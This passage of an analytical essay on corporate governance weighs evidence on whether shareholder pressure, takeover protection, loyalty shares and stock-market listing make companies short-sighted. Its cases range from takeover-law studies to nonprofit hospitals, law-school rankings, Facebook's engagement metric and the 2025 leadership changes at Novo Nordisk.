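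### Research cuts and profit targets

Finance chiefs admit in surveys that they would cut research to reach a profit target. In *The Influence of Institutional Investors on Myopic R&D Investment Behavior*, Bushee (1998) studied companies whose profits would fall unless they cut research, to test whether shareholders affect that choice.

Managers in this position were less likely to cut research spending when institutions owned more of the company. They were significantly more likely to cut it when a very large part of the company belonged to momentum traders, institutions that traded rapidly and bought shares that had recently risen. Because every company in the test faced a similar temptation, this comparison is stronger evidence than a comparison of research budgets in general. It does not rule out selection, because momentum traders like an unbroken run of good results and the managers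 who care most about such a run may attract them.

Share prices may be one reason for the pressure. In *Do Institutional Investors Prefer Near-Term Earnings Over Long-Run Value?*, Bushee found that where transient investors owned a lot of a company, its share price reflected near-term profits too heavily and distant ones too lightly. Trading against this error earned unusually high returns. A manager at such a company who gives up profit this year for more profit later can expect the share price to fall more than it should.

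The claim that institutional investors in general make managers short-sighted has less support. McConnell and Wahal (1998), in *Do Institution Investors Exacerbate Managerial Myopia?*, found that companies with more institutional owners invested more in buildings, equipment and research.

### Patents, and the value of an informed owner

Aghion, Van Reenen and Zingales (2013), in *Innovation and Institutional Ownership*, counted the patents of 803 US companies between 1991 and 1999, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often. Among companies that spent the same on research, those with ten percentage points more institutional ownership had 7% more patents on this measure, or about 188 instead of 176 at the average company. The same difference in ownership went with only about 2% more research spending, once they allowed for lasting differences between companies.

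They think institutions help by making managers less afraid for their careers. Suppose that half of all managers are talented, that risky projects succeed 60% of the time under talented managers and 30% of the time under untalented ones, and that outsiders cannot tell which managers are talented. After a failure, an outsider should think there is only a 36% chance that the manager is talented. Talented managers therefore have a reason to avoid risky projects, since 40% of theirs will fail through bad luck. A shareholder who has studied the manager can tell bad luck from bad judgement. If the study costs 1 million and has an expected benefit to the company of 20 million, it is worthwhile only for a shareholder who owns more than 5% of the company.

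The data fit this account fairly well. Chief executives were less likely to lose their jobs after a fall in profits when institutions owned more of the company. The link between institutional ownership and patents was also stronger in competitive industries, where new ideas are more likely to fail. If institutions increased patenting by pushing lazy managers to work harder, the link should have been weaker in those industries, because competition already pushes managers to work hard.

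But patience does not seem to be what mattered. An extra ten percentage points of ownership by dedicated investors was associated with about 13% more patents, and an extra ten points by transient investors with about 17% more, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Quasi-indexers trade little, yet their ownership had no link with patents. Aghion and colleagues suggest that investors need either a significant voice or a credible threat to sell, and that quasi-indexers have neither. Their result for transient investors appears to conflict with Bushee's, although Bushee found harm only at extremely high levels of transient ownership and only tested companies tempted to hide a fall in profits.

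Institutions may also buy shares in companies that they expect to innovate. To account for this, Aghion and colleagues used membership of the S&P 500. Many funds buy a company's shares when it joins the index, whatever they think of its research, and institutions own about 9 percentage points more of member companies than one would otherwise expect. The effect on patents estimated this way was about four times as large as before, so the researchers conclude that this selection had not inflated their main result.

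This test is weak evidence about how much the owners matter, because joining the index probably affects innovation in other ways too. Companies that join have usually grown and had strong share prices, though the link with patents survived an adjustment for the previous three years' returns. A more serious problem is that most of the new owners are quasi-indexers, the group with no link to patents. When the researchers used index membership to predict only the other institutions' stakes, the estimate implied that ten more percentage points of ownership would more than double a company's patents, which is hard to believe.

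### More discipline, less investment

*Do long-term investors improve corporate decision making?* by Harford, Kecskés and Mansi (2018) is the broadest study of long-term investors, covering about 3,000 listed companies between 1985 and 2012. Pamplin Magazine's *Forever investors boost shareholder return* describes the study's long-term investors as those who mean to hold for more than a year and trade infrequently. Companies with more of these investors manipulated their profits less, committed less fraud and replaced executives more often. These companies also produced more and better innovation, and had higher profits and lower risk.

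They also invested less overall, raised less outside money and paid more to shareholders. Critics of short-termism usually treat low investment and high payouts as signs of it. Harford and colleagues see them as signs that patient owners stop managers from wasting money, which would also explain the higher profits.

Derrien, Kecskés and Thesmar (2013) found that undervalued companies invested more, sold more new shares and paid out less when they had more long-term owners. Patient owners may therefore restrain spending in ordinary times but support it when a low share price would otherwise discourage managers from investing. That support is closer to what defenders of patient capital have in mind.

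Derrien and colleagues report that selection does not appear to explain their results. Selection is harder to rule out in the study by Harford and colleagues, where companies with patient owners later earned more than the stock market had expected. The owners may have improved these companies, or they may have been good at spotting companies that were about to improve.

Impatient investors can be useful when a company's market changes suddenly. *Adapting to Radical Change* (Giannetti and Yu, 2019) found that after shocks to competition in an industry, companies with more short-term institutional investors had smaller falls in sales and investment than similar companies, and did better in the long run. Investors who are ready to sell may push managers to adapt sooner.

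### How long large owners stay

A company can rely on patient shareholders only if they stay, and most large shareholders in Norway did not stay long. Bøhren, Priestley and Ødegaard (2006), in *The Duration of Equity Ownership at the Oslo Stock Exchange 1989–1999*, used the national share register to follow the owners of every non-financial company on the exchange. The largest owner held 28% of the shares on average, enough for real influence, compared with about 3% in the United States. Yet the average largest owner kept a stake for only 1.8 years, or 2.2 years at companies that stayed listed throughout. The foundations in Schröder and Thomsen's international sample, by contrast, had held theirs for 44 years on average.

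Under this strict measure, an owner who trims a stake from 30% to 29% counts as having left, as does one whose percentage shrinks because the company issues new shares. But other measures, such as how long an owner stayed among the five largest, gave similar results.

The averages also combine two kinds of owner. About 70% of large owners left within two years, but those who stayed past three years became less likely to leave the longer they stayed. At companies listed for the whole 11-year period, 12% of the largest owners kept their stake throughout. Foreign investors and financial institutions tended to leave soonest, while individuals and industrial companies stayed longer.

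Owners stayed longer at companies whose assets lasted longer. Patient owners seem to hold shares in companies that already have long horizons, which is why researchers keep worrying about selection.

Bøhren and colleagues found that, across all owners, companies performed worse the longer their owners stayed. They found no convincing evidence that performance determined how long owners stayed. The link between length of ownership and performance was negative for financial institutions and industrial companies but positive for individuals. They suggest that people watch their own money more closely than fund managers watch other people's. A fund may hold shares for ten years because it is patient or because it has stopped paying attention.

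### Extra votes for those who wait

France has tried to use the law to encourage investors to hold shares for longer. Before 2014, French companies could choose to issue loyalty shares, which carry two votes once the same investor has held them for at least two years. About two thirds did so, according to Belot, Ginglinger and Starks (2023). The Florange Act of March 2014 made double votes the default at the remaining listed companies, unless their shareholders voted to opt out.

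Any shareholder can earn the second vote, unlike the extra votes in a dual-class company, but an owner who never trades gains most. Suppose a family has owned 25 of a company's 100 shares for decades. If nobody else qualifies, the family has 50 of 125 votes, or 40%. If a third of the other investors' shares also qualify, it has a third of the votes. A family with a third of the shares would have half of the votes if nobody else qualified.

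Becht, Kamisarenka and Pajuste (2018), in *Loyalty Shares with Tenure Voting*, found that companies with one vote per share kept that rule despite the new default, except where the French state held a stake large enough to stop them. The new default had no significant effect on companies' characteristics or valuations.

*The Effect of Tenure-Based Voting Rights on Stock Market Attractiveness* (Bourveau, Brochet and Garel, 2018) reports that companies that ended up with double votes lost foreign institutional shareholders, and that their cost of capital rose relative to other companies'. Garel adds that the investors who withdrew included long-term ones. A law meant to reward patience therefore seems to have moved power from patient foreign funds to families and the state, which were already patient. The higher cost of capital also works against the law's aim, because it makes distant profits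 worth less today.

Belot and colleagues found more favourable results, with share prices rising at companies that newly adopted double votes and falling at those that opted out. This is hard to reconcile with a higher cost of capital, unless investors expected benefits that never came. But shareholders at each company decided whether to opt out, so the two groups probably differed in other ways. The most recent assessment, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Tenure-Based Voting Regimes Affect Minority Shareholders* (2025), accepts that loyalty shares make the shareholder base more stable but warns that they can entrench those in control. It recommends combining them with sunset clauses and protection for minority shareholders.

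Other proposals would reward patient investors with money instead of votes. Patrick Bolton and Frédéric Samama, whose plan Garel describes, would give investors who hold for several years a warrant, a right to buy new shares at a price fixed in advance. If that price is 100, each warrant is worth 30 if the shares reach 130 and nothing if they end at 95. The reward depends on the company's later value and gives nobody extra control. The Aspen Institute, a US research organisation, recommended a fee on share trades and lower taxes only for investors who hold for much longer than a year, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2013).

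The Long-Term Stock Exchange, founded by the entrepreneur Eric Ries, sets requirements for companies instead of shareholders. Listed companies must publish policies on matters such as long-term strategy, executive pay and relations with long-term investors. Ries had wanted investors to gain votes the longer they held their shares, but the exchange's rules do not require this, and shareholders can sell as freely as anywhere else. The exchange opened in September 2020, but its first two listings, the software companies Twilio and Asana, came only in August 2021. Both stayed listed on the New York Stock Exchange and already had dual-class shares. In 2025 the exchange petitioned the SEC to let companies report profits twice a year, and the SEC has since proposed allowing this.

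## Does insulation cause long-term behaviour, or only make managers' lives easier?

Because of the selection effect, protected companies can look patient even if the protection changes nothing. Suppose half of all founders intend to spend 10% of sales on research, the other half intend to spend 4%, and extra votes don't change what either group spends. If 80% of the research-minded founders get extra votes but only 20% of the others do, protected companies will spend 8.8% on average and unprotected ones 5.2%. Researchers can compare companies of the same size, age and industry, but they can't see what each founder intended.

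A better test needs a change in protection that the company did not choose. The Danish study of first-born sons used chance in this way, but it tested heirs as managers, not protection from shareholders. Researchers have mostly tested protection by using US state laws that made takeovers harder. They have tested the effect of a stock market listing by comparing listed companies with private ones, and by using market swings that led some companies to cancel their listings.

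### The quiet life

Between 1985 and 1991, thirty US states passed business combination laws, which gave managers something close to a veto over hostile takeovers (purchases of a company that its managers oppose). Many hostile takeovers in the 1980s relied on borrowed money, which the buyer repaid by selling parts of the company. The laws banned such sales, and mergers with the buyer, for three to five years unless the company's board had agreed before the buyer built up a large stake.

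In *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003) used these laws to study what managers do when they have less to fear. Each law applied to companies incorporated (legally registered) in the state, wherever their factories were. A Delaware company and a California company could therefore each own a factory in New York and face the same local economy there, while only the Delaware company was newly protected. If wages rose by 5% at the Delaware company's factory and by 4% at the other, the method would attribute the extra percentage point to Delaware's law. They made such comparisons across about 1,000 manufacturing companies between 1976 and 1995.

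After the laws passed, wages at protected companies rose by about 1% for factory workers and about 4% for office workers, and head offices added staff. The share of plants that these companies closed or sold each year fell by about 2 percentage points, from about 9%. The rate at which they built or bought plants also fell by about 2 points, from roughly 6.5%. Spending on existing plants and the companies' overall size did not change noticeably.

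Bertrand and Mullainathan conclude that the average manager wants a quiet life. Once managers no longer feared a takeover, they didn't start more projects that pay off late, as patient managers should have, or expand, as empire builders should have. Closing a plant means confronting unions and dismissing people, and opening one means finding a good project and learning a new business. Higher wages may also reduce conflict with staff.

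The higher wages could have been an investment in loyal and skilled workers, which would take time to pay off. However, protected plants fell by more than one percentile in their industry's productivity ranking, and the fall was largest two or more years after the laws. Their return on capital fell by 0.8 percentage points, from an average of 21%. The profit result is less secure than the productivity one, because it almost disappeared when the researchers let plants of different sizes follow different trends. The data also exclude research spending, where patience would be most likely to show.

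Atanassov (2013), in *Do Hostile Takeovers Stifle Innovation?*, found that companies in states with the new antitakeover laws later obtained fewer patents, and less frequently cited ones, than companies elsewhere. Most of the decline came two or more years after the laws, as one would expect if managers had started fewer ambitious projects.

### Were the laws a clean experiment?

Both studies assume that companies had little protection before the laws and much more afterwards. Karpoff and Wittry (2015), in *Institutional and political economy considerations in natural experiments*, argue that this assumption is wrong. Thirty-eight states had older, very strict takeover laws until a Supreme Court decision effectively invalidated them in June 1982. A study that starts in 1976 therefore counts several years of strong protection as years of weak protection.

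States also passed other kinds of takeover law in the same period. Some confirmed that companies could use a poison pill, a rule that lets other shareholders buy new shares very cheaply if anyone acquires more than a set stake without the board's approval. The new shares shrink the buyer's stake and make the takeover prohibitively expensive. Of the 36 states that eventually adopted business combination laws, only two did so without another type of takeover law already in place or in the same bill. Share prices fell more on news of poison pill laws than on news of business combination laws, which suggests that investors thought the pill laws mattered at least as much.

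The laws also did not surprise every company. At least 46 companies lobbied for them, often while facing a bid. In July 1987 the oil company Mesa Petroleum announced that it planned to buy shares in the aircraft maker Boeing, and Washington State passed a business combination law within two weeks. Other companies opted out of their state's laws, and at least 15% of companies in a standard database already had their own takeover defences.

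Karpoff and Wittry repeated Atanassov's analysis with his data. Once they accounted for other takeover laws, court rulings and lobbying, business combination laws had no effect on patents at the typical company. Patents did fall among the 25 companies in the data that had lobbied for these laws, and at companies covered by poison pill laws. Atanassov's broader conclusion, that protection reduces innovation, could therefore still be right, but the evidence for it now comes from poison pill laws. However, companies covered by a third type of takeover law received more citations per patent, a result for which Karpoff and Wittry say they have no good explanation.

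An earlier version of *Institutional and Legal Context in Natural Experiments* (2018) could not repeat the factory study exactly because it lacked the confidential census data. In a similar test using company accounts, the link between business combination laws and lower profits disappeared, but several other forms of takeover protection were still associated with lower profits. The quiet life finding is therefore less certain than its fame suggests, though the corrected results do not show that protection helps. The published version reports that the conclusions of nine earlier studies change substantially after such corrections.

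Karpoff and Wittry simulated data in which only the pre-1982 laws mattered and business combination laws had no effect. The usual method still produced a statistically significant effect of business combination laws in 52% of trials. The average estimate also had the wrong sign, so protection seemed to lower an outcome it had raised.

Repeated use of the same laws also makes false positives more likely. More than 40 papers have followed Bertrand and Mullainathan in using takeover laws, each looking at different outcomes. If researchers test 40 outcomes that the laws did not affect, about two should pass the usual 5% significance test by chance. *Reusing Natural Experiments*, by Werner, Ringgenberg and Heath, finds that many published results on business combination laws are no longer significant after an adjustment for repeated testing.

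### The Massachusetts experiment

A buyer can defeat a poison pill by persuading shareholders to elect new directors, who then cancel it. Where shareholders elect the whole board every year, the buyer can do this within weeks. On a staggered board, only some directors, typically a third, face election each year. With nine directors and three seats up each year, a buyer who wins every vote has three seats after the first election and must wait another year for a majority. Few buyers will keep their money and plans on hold for that long.

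In March 1990, the British company BTR offered to buy Norton, a Massachusetts maker of sandpaper and ceramics, for 50% more than its share price a month earlier. BTR also asked Norton's shareholders to replace the board. Norton's managers asked the state's politicians for help, and the politicians compared the bid to a British invasion. On 17 April the legislature passed a law giving every company incorporated in Massachusetts a staggered board. Less than two weeks later, Norton's managers sold the company to a French buyer for more than BTR had offered.

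Norton had lobbied for the law, but it changed the boards of many companies that had not lobbied for it. *Can Staggered Boards Improve Value?* (Daines, Li and Wang, 2021) followed 57 of them until 1997 and compared each with two similar companies from the same industry in other states. The table shows how much more the Massachusetts companies' results rose after the law than those of the comparison companies. "Innovating" companies were young or spent heavily on research, and stock market analysts covered some of them.

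| Measure | All affected companies | Innovating companies | Innovating companies with analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tobin's q | 14% | 18% | 25% |
| Spending on research, buildings and equipment | 9% | 13% | 19% |
| Patents | 10% | 13% | 23% |
| Return on assets | 1.6 points | 2.1 points | 3.4 points |

Companies that were neither young nor research-intensive showed no clear change in Tobin's q. The gains were largest at companies that analysts watched, which fits the idea that stock-market pressure had made their managers hold back. Their patents also drew on a slightly wider range of earlier technologies, a sign of more experimentation. Patient shareholders seem to have followed. Institutions' average stake in the affected companies rose by about 4 percentage points from 26%, and the dedicated investors described in the previous section held a larger part of it.

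This is the best evidence so far that protection can cause patience, but it comes from only 57 companies in one state. About half were in information technology, which boomed in the 1990s. Daines and colleagues found a similar rise in q when they compared the companies only with Californian ones. They found no rise among 33 Massachusetts companies that already had staggered boards or dual-class shares. That makes a general Massachusetts boom a less likely explanation, though only ten of the 33 were technology companies.

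*Staggered Boards and Long-Term Firm Value, Revisited* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2016) summarises a study of the same law by Cremers, Litov and Sepe, who interpreted its effects differently. According to Daines and colleagues, that study found higher values among Massachusetts companies in general but no additional rise among those whose boards the law had changed. If so, something other than the change to boards may have raised values. Daines and colleagues reply that their own comparison companies were a closer match in industry, size and age.

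The affected companies' share prices fell when the law passed, which is also awkward for the favourable verdict. Daines and colleagues suggest that investors were still learning how the new defences worked. That is plausible, since poison pills were only a few years old, but it means the verdict depends on the following seven years, when much else could have affected the companies.

Staggered boards look worse at large, established companies. In 2010 one Delaware court ruling weakened them at some companies, and a second reversed it within two months. Cohen and Wang (2017), in *Reexamining Staggered Boards and Shareholder Value*, studied how share prices moved and concluded that investors regarded staggered boards as harmful, mainly at companies worth more than about $1 billion. Wang, who also co-wrote the Massachusetts study, sees no conflict between the results because the companies were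 so different. But share prices show only what investors expected, and if investors misjudged staggered boards in 1990, they may have done so again in 2010.

### Private companies invest more

Most US companies never face a hostile bid because they have no listed shares. *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist, 2014) compared about 99,000 private companies between 2001 and 2011 with listed companies of similar size in the same industries. The private companies' accounts came from a database that accounting firms supply without naming their clients.

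The private companies invested substantially more than similar listed ones, even though a listing makes it cheaper to raise money. When investment opportunities changed, the private companies also adjusted their investment about four times as much.

Private and listed companies differ in many ways, and this comparison alone can't show which differences matter. The researchers therefore looked at companies that listed without raising new money, so that only their ownership changed. These companies invested more, and responded more to opportunities, in the five years before listing than afterwards. But owners choose when to list, and may do so just as rapid growth is ending.

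Another test helps show whether managers underinvest because of short-term pressure or because they prefer a quiet life. Lazy managers should underinvest whether or not share prices react to profits, but managers trying to support the share price should underinvest most where it reacts strongly to profit announcements. Asker and colleagues found no difference in how listed and private companies responded to investment opportunities in industries where share prices did not react to profit news. Where prices reacted more, listed companies responded less, while private companies responded as much as in other industries. Listed companies with many short-term institutional owners were also especially unresponsive.

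This is persuasive evidence that the stock market, and not just idleness, restrains investment at many listed companies. The evidence mostly concerns smaller listed companies, because few private companies are as large as a typical listed one. The largest tenth of listed companies responded to investment opportunities much more than the rest. Not all studies agree, however. Asker and colleagues cite one in which listed natural gas producers responded more to gas prices than private producers did, and another that found no productivity gains at US manufacturers after investors took them off the stock market.

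### Inventors after a listing

If a company lists its shares just after its best invention, its later work will look worse even if the listing does no harm. Bernstein (2015), in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, tried to avoid this problem by comparing companies that filed to list in the United States and completed the offering with companies that filed but withdrew and stayed private.

Withdrawals are not random either, since investors may have seen something wrong with the company. Bernstein therefore used movements in the NASDAQ, a technology-heavy US share index, in the weeks after each filing, when banks were gathering orders from investors. A company that files just before the market drops is more likely to withdraw than an equally good one that files before a rise. A few weeks of market movements should have little effect on a company's inventions years later, so they can be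 treated as a roughly random influence on which companies go public.

Stanford Graduate School of Business (2013) reports that citations per patent fell by about 40% in the five years after companies went public, while companies that withdrew their offerings and stayed private continued as before. Almost a third of the withdrawals came in 2000, when the dot-com bubble burst, and a long slump could distort the comparison by leaving private companies short of money. That should have reduced innovation at the companies that withdrew, so the estimate would understate how much listing harms innovation.

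It is less clear that shareholder pressure explains the decline. Many skilled inventors left after the offering, and those who stayed became less productive. Some may have left because they could finally sell their shares, which would happen even if a founder held all the votes. Listed companies also partly changed how they innovated, by hiring new inventors and buying inventions from outside. The fall in the quality of their own research therefore does not mean that they innovated less overall.

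### When protection produces patience and when it produces slack

The results fit together better if the effect of insulation depends on how well outsiders can judge what a company is doing. Investors can judge an old factory fairly well, so protection from takeover mainly spares its managers the trouble of closing it when they should. A young company's research may look like waste for years, so its managers have more reason to fear that investors will misjudge it. Daines and colleagues found the same divide in a wider sample of US companies between 1990 and 2007. Staggered boards were associated with a Tobin's q about 11% higher at young, small companies whose shares were hard to trade, and about 3% lower at the rest. The comparison was observational, so selection could explain the differences, but they match the pattern in Massachusetts.

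Dual-class companies show a similar pattern, with an early advantage that fades as they age. Karpoff and Wittry (2022), in *Corporate takeover defenses*, review the research and conclude that the costs and benefits of takeover defences vary between companies and over each company's life. Daines and colleagues therefore suggest that young companies combine a staggered board with a sunset clause.

The effect also depends on competition. *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?* (Giroud and Mueller, 2010) found that business combination laws lowered performance only in industries with little competition, where wages and overheads also rose. This suggests that strong rivals limit how complacent managers can become, whoever protects them from shareholders. However, the study relies on the same disputed laws, so its evidence isn't conclusive.

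Sapra, Subramanian and Subramanian argue in *Corporate Governance and Innovation* that innovation is highest where takeovers are either easy or almost impossible, and lowest in between. They explain this by a trade-off between what managers would lose with their jobs and the premium a buyer would pay for an innovative company. On this view, a law that only weakly deters takeovers could reduce innovation, while a staggered board, which is very hard for a buyer to overcome, could increase it. This would explain why the Massachusetts results look so different from the others, though the paper's evidence also comes partly from state takeover laws.

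The largest difference may be who supervises managers after shareholders lose power. Bertrand and Mullainathan cite a sample of large US companies in which 90% of chief executives owned less than 5% of the shares. Takeover laws freed such managers from one source of discipline without replacing it. In an earlier study, the same researchers found that chief executives' pay rose after the laws, and rose more where no large shareholder sat on the board. Private companies usually have an owner who runs the business or watches it closely, so they can avoid stock-market pressure without leaving managers unsupervised.

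A controlling family or an active foundation board could play the same role. A foundation whose directors also sit on the company's board is closer to the case of the protected manager, because the people who should object to a quiet life also benefit from it. None of these experiments tests that directly. They cover US companies, and the takeover studies concern listed companies whose managers gained protection but not a controlling owner. The comparison of listed and private companies is the most relevant to foundations, and it agrees with the finding that unlisted foundation-owned companies earn more than listed ones. Foundations also hold their shares for decades, while the Massachusetts study followed companies for seven years after the law and Bernstein's followed inventors for five years after the listing.

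## Which pressures remain when shareholders cannot press?

Shareholders do not seem to be the main source of metric pressure, because organisations without them also face it. Nonprofit hospitals and most American law schools have no shareholders, so nobody can buy control of them or profit from a rise in their value, but they still change their behaviour when money or prestige depends on a metric. Companies controlled by a founder or a foundation do too, though it is harder to tell whether they are giving in to pressure or responding sensibly to the market.

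### Nonprofit hospitals and a new payment

In 1990, California began paying extra to hospitals that treated many poor patients. *Hospital Ownership and Public Medical Spending* (Duggan, 2000) compared how 397 hospitals with different kinds of owner responded. A hospital qualified if at least 25% of its costs went on patients who had no insurance or relied on Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. The following year, it received between $240 and $1,052 extra for each day a Medicaid patient spent there. Uninsured patients counted towards the 25% but brought no daily payment, so they remained unprofitable.

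A hospital just below the threshold could gain about $3 million the next year by attracting a few more poor patients. The theory behind the nursing home example in the second section predicts that nonprofit managers will respond less to such an incentive, because they cannot keep the profit. The table shows how the state's poor patients moved between hospitals.

| Type of hospital | Share of Medicaid patients, 1990 | 1995 | Share of uninsured patients, 1990 | 1995 |
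|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private nonprofit | 45.1% | 55.8% | 47.9% | 41.5% |
| Private for-profit | 12.4% | 14.9% | 14.5% | 10.5% |
| Public | 42.5% | 29.3% | 37.6% | 48.0% |

For-profit and nonprofit private hospitals both took a larger share of the patients who had become profitable and a smaller share of those who had not. More people also became eligible for Medicaid in these years, so Duggan adjusted for where each hospital's patients lived. Among hospitals near or above the threshold, the for-profit ones admitted about 540 more Medicaid patients a year in response to the programme. The increase at nonprofit hospitals was about 160 patients larger, a difference that could be due to chance. Nonprofit hospitals had more beds on average (227 against 135), so their response may have been weaker relative to their size, but it was still strong given that their managers could not legally keep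 the gain.

California wanted hospitals to admit more Medicaid patients, so their use of the money is more troubling than the response itself. For every $100 that a nonprofit hospital received from the programme, its net worth rose by about $85, nearly all of it in financial assets. Duggan found no significant rise in spending on care, equipment or buildings. Infant deaths did not fall faster in the areas where more Medicaid births moved to private hospitals.

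Duggan concludes that nonprofit managers are no more altruistic than for-profit ones. That goes a little too far, because few for-profit hospitals received much money and the estimate of what they did with it is very imprecise. A nonprofit might also build up savings to protect its patients from a later cut in funding, much as foundation-owned companies hold more equity than others. But the programme was meant to improve care for the poor, and five years later there was little sign that it had.

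Only the public hospitals ignored the incentive. They had nothing to gain from it, because local governments cut their subsidies by about a dollar for every dollar the programme paid. Ignoring the incentive did not obviously benefit their patients.

Duggan's *Hospital Market Structure and the Behavior of Not-for-Profit Hospitals* found that nonprofit hospitals responded more to the same payments in areas with many for-profit hospitals. Differences in their finances did not explain this, and Duggan thinks stronger competition probably does. The make-up of nonprofit hospitals' boards also varied with the presence of for-profit rivals, which suggests that competition can change who governs an organisation as well as what it does.

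### Law schools and their rankings

The magazine *U.S. News & World Report* ranks American law schools every year. It has no authority over the schools and gives them no money. But applicants, employers and donors read the ranking, so a school that falls in it can lose them.

Organisations can often satisfy outsiders with a report or a new committee without changing how they work. Sauder and Espeland's *The discipline of rankings* uses a case study of law schools to explain why this defence failed against rankings. It draws on two ideas from the philosopher Michel Foucault, surveillance (outsiders are always watching) and normalisation (everyone is compared against one standard). Together these changed how people in the schools saw legal education. The rankings worked partly by coercion and partly by attraction, since staff feared a fall but also enjoyed a rise.

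If a ranking rewards the median test score of new full-time students, a school can raise that median without improving its teaching. It can move scholarships from low-income applicants to high scorers, or admit weaker applicants to a part-time course that the ranking leaves out. Espeland and Sauder's wider research, which relied heavily on interviews, describes schools doing both.

Interviews can show how people respond to a ranking, but not how much worse the education became. Some schools may also have improved because a ranking exposed weaknesses. Still, the law schools are a clear example of how a metric can put pressure on institutions without owners. Deans faced no threat of takeover, but if they ignored the ranking, they risked losing good students to schools that paid attention to it.

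### Facebook's engagement formula

Mark Zuckerberg held a majority of Facebook's votes, so other shareholders could not overrule him. In January 2018 he announced that the News Feed, the stream of posts that users see first, would favour contact with friends and family over professional content such as videos. He said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook, and presented this as a sacrifice for the long term. Extra votes are supposed to let founders make this kind of decision.

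Internal memos described by Hagey and Horwitz (2021) in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* show another motive. Comments, likes and reshares fell in 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook altogether. The company therefore built a measure called meaningful social interactions and ranked posts by how highly they were likely to score on it. A like was worth 1 point, a reaction such as an angry face 5, and a substantial comment 30, with adjustments for how well the people knew each other.

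Before those adjustments, the formula did not distinguish friendly exchanges from arguments. A holiday photo with 200 likes would earn 200 points, while a provocative political post with 20 long, furious comments would earn 600.

Time spent on the site fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted. Tests in August 2018 showed that the change slowed the decline in comments and mostly raised the number of people using Facebook each day. But that summer many users told the company's researchers that their feeds had got worse. Researchers later found that misinformation and violent content were especially common among reshared posts. In 2019 two of them reported that a Polish party's social media team had increased the share of its posts that were negative from half to 80%, and that the team blamed the new formula.

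Facebook's data scientists proposed several remedies, including no longer favouring posts that the formula predicted long chains of strangers would share. This change reduced the spread of false content in early tests, and Facebook adopted it for civic and health information in spring 2020. According to a memo by Anna Stepanov, who led the team, Zuckerberg was open to testing it more widely but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact", MSI being the company's abbreviation for its own measure. In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely political posts were to draw comments and shares.

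A company spokesman replied that a ranking change had not caused the world's divisions, and that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Lars Backstrom, an engineering executive, said that people will exploit any such system to some extent, and that the company had a team to limit the damage. Both points are fair. The evidence also comes from leaked documents that journalists selected, and some of the loudest complaints came from publishers and parties that had lost traffic.

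The Stepanov memo is nevertheless hard to reconcile with the idea that voting control frees a company from metric pressure. Zuckerberg had accepted a fall in one measure, time spent, but then resisted his own researchers to protect another. Shareholders may have influenced him indirectly, since advertising supplied nearly all of Facebook's revenue and investors watch user numbers. But the fear of losing users would have existed without shareholders, and it was partly a fear for the company's distant future, which can also lead a manager to chase a bad metric.

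### Novo Nordisk removes its leaders

Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of the diabetes drug Ozempic and the weight-loss drug Wegovy, is among the large listed companies best protected from shareholder pressure, because the Novo Nordisk Foundation holds 28% of its capital and 77% of its votes. On 16 May 2025 the company said that its chief executive, Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen, would leave. Sales, profits and the share price had almost tripled in his eight years in charge.

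Novo Nordisk's announcement of 16 May 2025 gives recent market challenges and the decline in its share price since mid-2024 as reasons for the change of chief executive. The price had fallen by more than half, according to DCAT Value Chain Insights' *Novo Nordisk CEO to Step Down*. The foundation had started the discussion about a faster succession and asked for more influence on the company's board. The foundation's chairman, Lars Rebien Sørensen, who had run the company from 2000 to 2016, joined the board's meetings as an observer on the day of the announcement.

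On 10 September 2025, Novo Nordisk's new chief executive, Mike Doustdar, announced that the company would cut about 9,000 of its 78,400 jobs, around 5,000 of them in Denmark. The company expected to save 8 billion kroner a year by the end of 2026 and to spend the money on research programmes and on selling its diabetes and obesity drugs. The cuts cost about 8 billion kroner, so Novo Nordisk lowered its forecast for 2025 growth in operating profit from 10–16% to 4–10%.

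The foundation then replaced most of the board. The directors wanted to add a few people with new skills, while the foundation wanted a broader change. Novo Nordisk announced on 21 October 2025 that the two sides could not agree and that the chairman, the vice chairman and five independent directors would leave. Fortune (2025) quoted an observer who could not remember such a large shake-up in almost 20 years. Shareholders elected Sørensen as chairman on 14 November, according to Novo Nordisk's report of the meeting (2025).

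The Novo Nordisk Foundation (2025) said that Sørensen would serve for two to three years, help the new management regain growth and find a successor. He also remained chairman of the foundation. Hansmann and Thomsen found that some overlap between foundation and company boards can be useful. But Sørensen leads both boards, which makes the foundation less independent in judging whether its own rescue plan is working.

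Novo Nordisk's results in 2026 have been better than it expected, though weak by its earlier standards. In November it raised its forecast for the change in sales and adjusted operating profit for the year from between −6% and 0% to between −2% and +2%. Its shares rose 4.5% on the news, according to Morningstar's *Novo Nordisk Lifts Outlook as Rollout of Wegovy Weight-Loss Pill Continues* (2026). *Wegovy-Nachfrage treibt Novo Nordisk Gewinn an* (trend, 2026) reports that the new Wegovy pill brought in 5.4 billion kroner in the third quarter and that adjusted operating profit rose 27% at constant exchange rates.

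That 27% overstates the recovery. Novo Nordisk's *Novo raises full-year outlook on continued GLP-1 momentum* reports adjusted operating profit of 31.7 billion kroner for the quarter. Unadjusted profit fell 9% to 23.0 billion because the company wrote down the value of an experimental drug and some manufacturing assets. Both percentages imply a profit of about 25 billion a year earlier, so the 2025 figure in the adjusted comparison still seems to include the restructuring charge of about 9 billion. If it excluded that charge, adjusted profit would have fallen. The charge also makes the rise in net profit for the first nine months look larger, which Europa Press' *Novo gana un 14% más hasta septiembre y eleva previsiones anuales* (2026) reports as 14%.

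It is too early to credit the new leaders with what has gone well. Drugs take many years to develop, so most of the work on the Wegovy pill came before they took over. The leadership change is also still under way, since the finance chief leaves at the end of December. Jørgensen has already found another senior post. Jæger (2026), in *Tidligere Novo-direktør lander ny post*, reports that he will become chairman of Lundbeck, another foundation-controlled Danish drug company.

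### Job cuts at Bosch

The shares of Bosch's parent company do not trade on any exchange, but in September 2025 Bosch announced about 13,000 job cuts, mostly in Germany, to close an annual cost gap of 2.5 billion euros in its car parts business. Demand for cars was weak, the switch to electric vehicles was slower than Bosch had planned for, and Chinese suppliers were competing on price.

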